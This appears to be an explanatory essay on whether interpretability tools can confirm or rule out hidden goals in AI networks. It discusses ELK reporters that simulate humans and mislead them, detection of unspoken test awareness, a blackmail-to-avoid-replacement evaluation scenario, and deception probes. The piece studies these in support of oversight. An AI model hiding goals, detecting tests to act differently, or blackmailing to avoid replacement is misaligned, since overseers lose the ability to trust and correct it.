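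The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a person would be fooled. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the difference with Bayes nets, diagrams that show how uncertain quantities depend on each other. The predictor and the person each have a net. The direct translator maps the hidden quantities in the predictor's net onto those in the person's. The human simulator maps only the observations, then fills in the hidden quantities by reasoning as the person would.

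Direct translation is especially hard if the two nets divide up the world differently. The predictor might track trillions of atoms and have no single quantity that corresponds to "the diamond". A network might also have no simple counterpart to a person's idea of a goal.

ARC offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. It judged each one by looking for a counterexample, a scenario in which the training method still produces a reporter that misleads people. The table lists some of the main ideas and how they could fail.

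| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Prefer the simplest reporter | Modelling a person may be simpler than translating an unfamiliar way of representing the world |
| Prefer the fastest reporter | Reasoning as a person would may also take less computation |
| Reward answers that differ when the world differs but the pictures don't | The reporter could vary its answer to a trivial question and still report that the diamond is safe |
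| Penalise a reporter that works with many different predictors | It could first test whether it is connected to the right predictor, and simulate a person only if it is |
| Train a separate model of human answers and penalise reporters that use it | The reporter could contain a disguised simulator that is no use for this separate task |

These counterexamples are good reasons not to rely on any of the methods for a guarantee, but they don't show how likely training is to produce a human simulator. For a particular network, direct translation might well be easier to learn, especially if the network's concepts are close to human ones. But a checker who looked only at answers people could already judge couldn't tell which of the two training had produced.

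Suppose people train an interpreter on their own judgements of its reports about a network's goals. When asked whether the network wants high grades, the interpreter might predict what a careful human auditor would conclude and report that. Its answer would be right whenever the auditor's would have been, but it would add nothing in the cases where people need help. People could easily mistake the answer for confirmation because it agrees with what they already believe.

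Planted goals help because the researchers know the answer, while an ordinary auditor would be fooled. A human simulator would tend to fail on these cases unless it detected the test. Planted goals don't remove the problem, since they only cover goals that people can describe.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

The pessimist's fourth premise, that nobody can independently check the interpreter's report, is too strong as a general rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reports about whether Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test, which nobody could observe. One scenario tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer after learning that the engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, the model declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the autoencoder's explanations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed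 to manipulate me."

To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers read the activations at 50 random tokens in each response. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. An automated grader made these judgements and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

They couldn't compare the results with the model's true belief, so they made three changes that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved with it:

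- **Tests and ordinary use.** On 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, the measure flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test.
- **Steering.** Pushing the activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it.
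- **Realism.** When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the falls were small enough to be chance.

Each result has another possible explanation. The autoencoder might respond to text that looks like an exam question, whatever the model believes about it. The steering direction came from prompts that mentioned testing, so it might add the topic of testing rather than a belief. Explaining all three results this way is harder, so the researchers' conclusion that the method can detect unspoken awareness seems reasonable.

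The amount of awareness is much less certain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the measure even showed less awareness than the model expressed openly, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. They recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

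A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The researchers object that the question might prompt the model to notice clues it had missed, and that the answer depends on the model's honesty. The autoencoder receives only one activation at a time, so it has less opportunity to reach new conclusions, and its training rewards it for capturing what the activation contains. They hope it might therefore report honestly about a dishonest model. But it starts as a copy of that model, so this would need testing on models known to deceive.

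The same approach could test the claim that a network wants high grades. A checker could tell the network that nobody will grade an answer, or change how much a grade matters, and see whether the supposed representation of grades and the network's choices change as predicted. This works because people know what ought to affect a desire for grades. If the interpreter reported a goal that no person could describe, checkers wouldn't know which changes to make or what to expect from them.

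### Does the explanation help predict behaviour?

A checker can also test a goal claim in Dennett's sense, by giving it to a predictor and seeing whether the predictions improve. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built an early benchmark for doing this with explanations in general. It covered 12 topics, including power seeking and the goals of language models, and worked as follows:

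1. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions from templates and recorded how likely a language model was to answer "yes" to each.
2. An explanation method added an explanation to every example.
3. GPT-4 saw the ten examples most similar to a new question, with their answers and explanations, and predicted the model's answer to the new one.
4. A control condition gave GPT-4 the same examples without explanations.

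The new questions contained phrases that were not in the examples, so copying the answer from the nearest example was unreliable. The researchers also avoided questions with correct answers. If a model is good at calculus, a calculus lesson would help someone predict its answers without explaining anything about the model. Claims about goals can have the same problem, because "it wants to be right" predicts the behaviour of any competent network on questions where people know the right answer.

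Mills and colleagues concluded that none of the four kinds of explanation beat the control on average. For one of the two models tested, prediction error, measured as a divergence, averaged 0.10 in the control condition and 0.09–0.10 with explanations. For the other, it averaged 0.08 in the control condition and 0.08–0.10 with explanations. The predictor's limits don't fully explain this result, because true explanations improved its predictions in a separate check.

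Those models were small by today's standards and the explanation methods much simpler, so the result has little bearing on what a current interpreter could do. The comparison with a control is still useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tasks used to test their autoencoders. The tasks therefore don't show that the explanations add anything to the text. As a minimum standard, testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt.

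For the network in the example, a checker could give three groups of predictors the same prompts, and also tell the second group that the network wants users to be helped and the third that it wants high grades. The second and third groups should predict equally well on questions where graders are right. If the third group did clearly better on questions where graders are wrong, that would be good evidence for the interpreter's report in the predictive sense. It would not show that the network represents grades internally, or that it would pursue them in a situation unlike any in the test.

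### Why "there is no hidden goal" is harder to confirm

If an interpreter reports that a network has a hidden goal, it can identify a representation in the network and predict what will happen when people alter that representation. People can then test the prediction. The result could mislead them, for example if the alteration works through a pathway that is normally inactive, but they have something definite to investigate.

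A report that a network has no hidden goal gives checkers nothing similar to test. The goal might be spread over many parts of the network, or depend on a trigger that no test includes. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) gives this difficulty as one of his main reasons for doubting that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. He asks how much of a model people would have to understand to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive circuit, and whether even 99.99% would be enough.

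Even a small unexplained part of a large model can be big. In a model with 32 billion weights, 0.1% is 32 million weights, more than 1,800 times as many as in the network that Astra identified as playing Breakout. That many weights could easily hold something important, though the unexplained part need not be a separate set of weights.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a network, they could run only that part. This is a good idea in principle, because a hidden goal in the rest couldn't affect anything, so nobody would have to prove that it was absent. But another commenter replies that no explanation so far covers more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain. A third objects that people may overestimate how much they understand, since the exact values in a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could carry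 information that the labels don't mention.

### How much partial evidence is worth

Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The usual argument is that a deceptive system can easily say the right things, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. He now thinks this argument holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability can't meet either, because interpretability tools make errors and miss things. He isn't very confident in his forecast, and doesn't feel able to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

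He thinks the work can still provide evidence whose errors differ from those of other methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues for using several methods that each add some confidence.

Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a network has a hidden goal, and that a search for one never raises a false alarm. Without the training data, the best agents in Anthropic's auditing game found the planted goal at most 15% of the time. If a search that weak found nothing, the 10% would fall only to 8.6%. If a search that detects half of all hidden goals found nothing, it would fall to about 5%. If five such searches found nothing, it would fall to about 0.3% if their errors were independent, but only to about 5% if they all missed the same networks.

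Several mediocre methods could together provide strong evidence that a network has no hidden goal, if they fail for different reasons. Many behavioural methods could fail at once if the network can detect tests, and all the methods would fail if its goal were hidden from every tool people use.

Another commenter argues that developers don't need certainty about a single network, because AI development tends towards one of two outcomes. Either models secretly protect flawed goals and pass them on, or they help to make each successor better aligned. Developers would then only need evidence about whether deception is high and rising or low and falling. Measures that are only good for comparisons, such as the one for evaluation awareness, would suit this purpose. But a falling measure could mean that newer models are better at hiding deception, so the measure would need to be tested again for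 each new generation. The commenter acknowledges that the argument depends on further assumptions.

In another exchange, a commenter mentioned that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. A probe that fell well short of that could still help people decide which conversations to examine more closely.

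Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a company argues that a problem is absent. It describes severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely" in the models it covers, and supports this with four less confident claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while evidence from deliberately adversarial training and evidence from the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely". The combined case can be stronger than any one of these, but only to the extent that they don't share the same weakness. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken both the alignment assessment and the lessons from earlier models.
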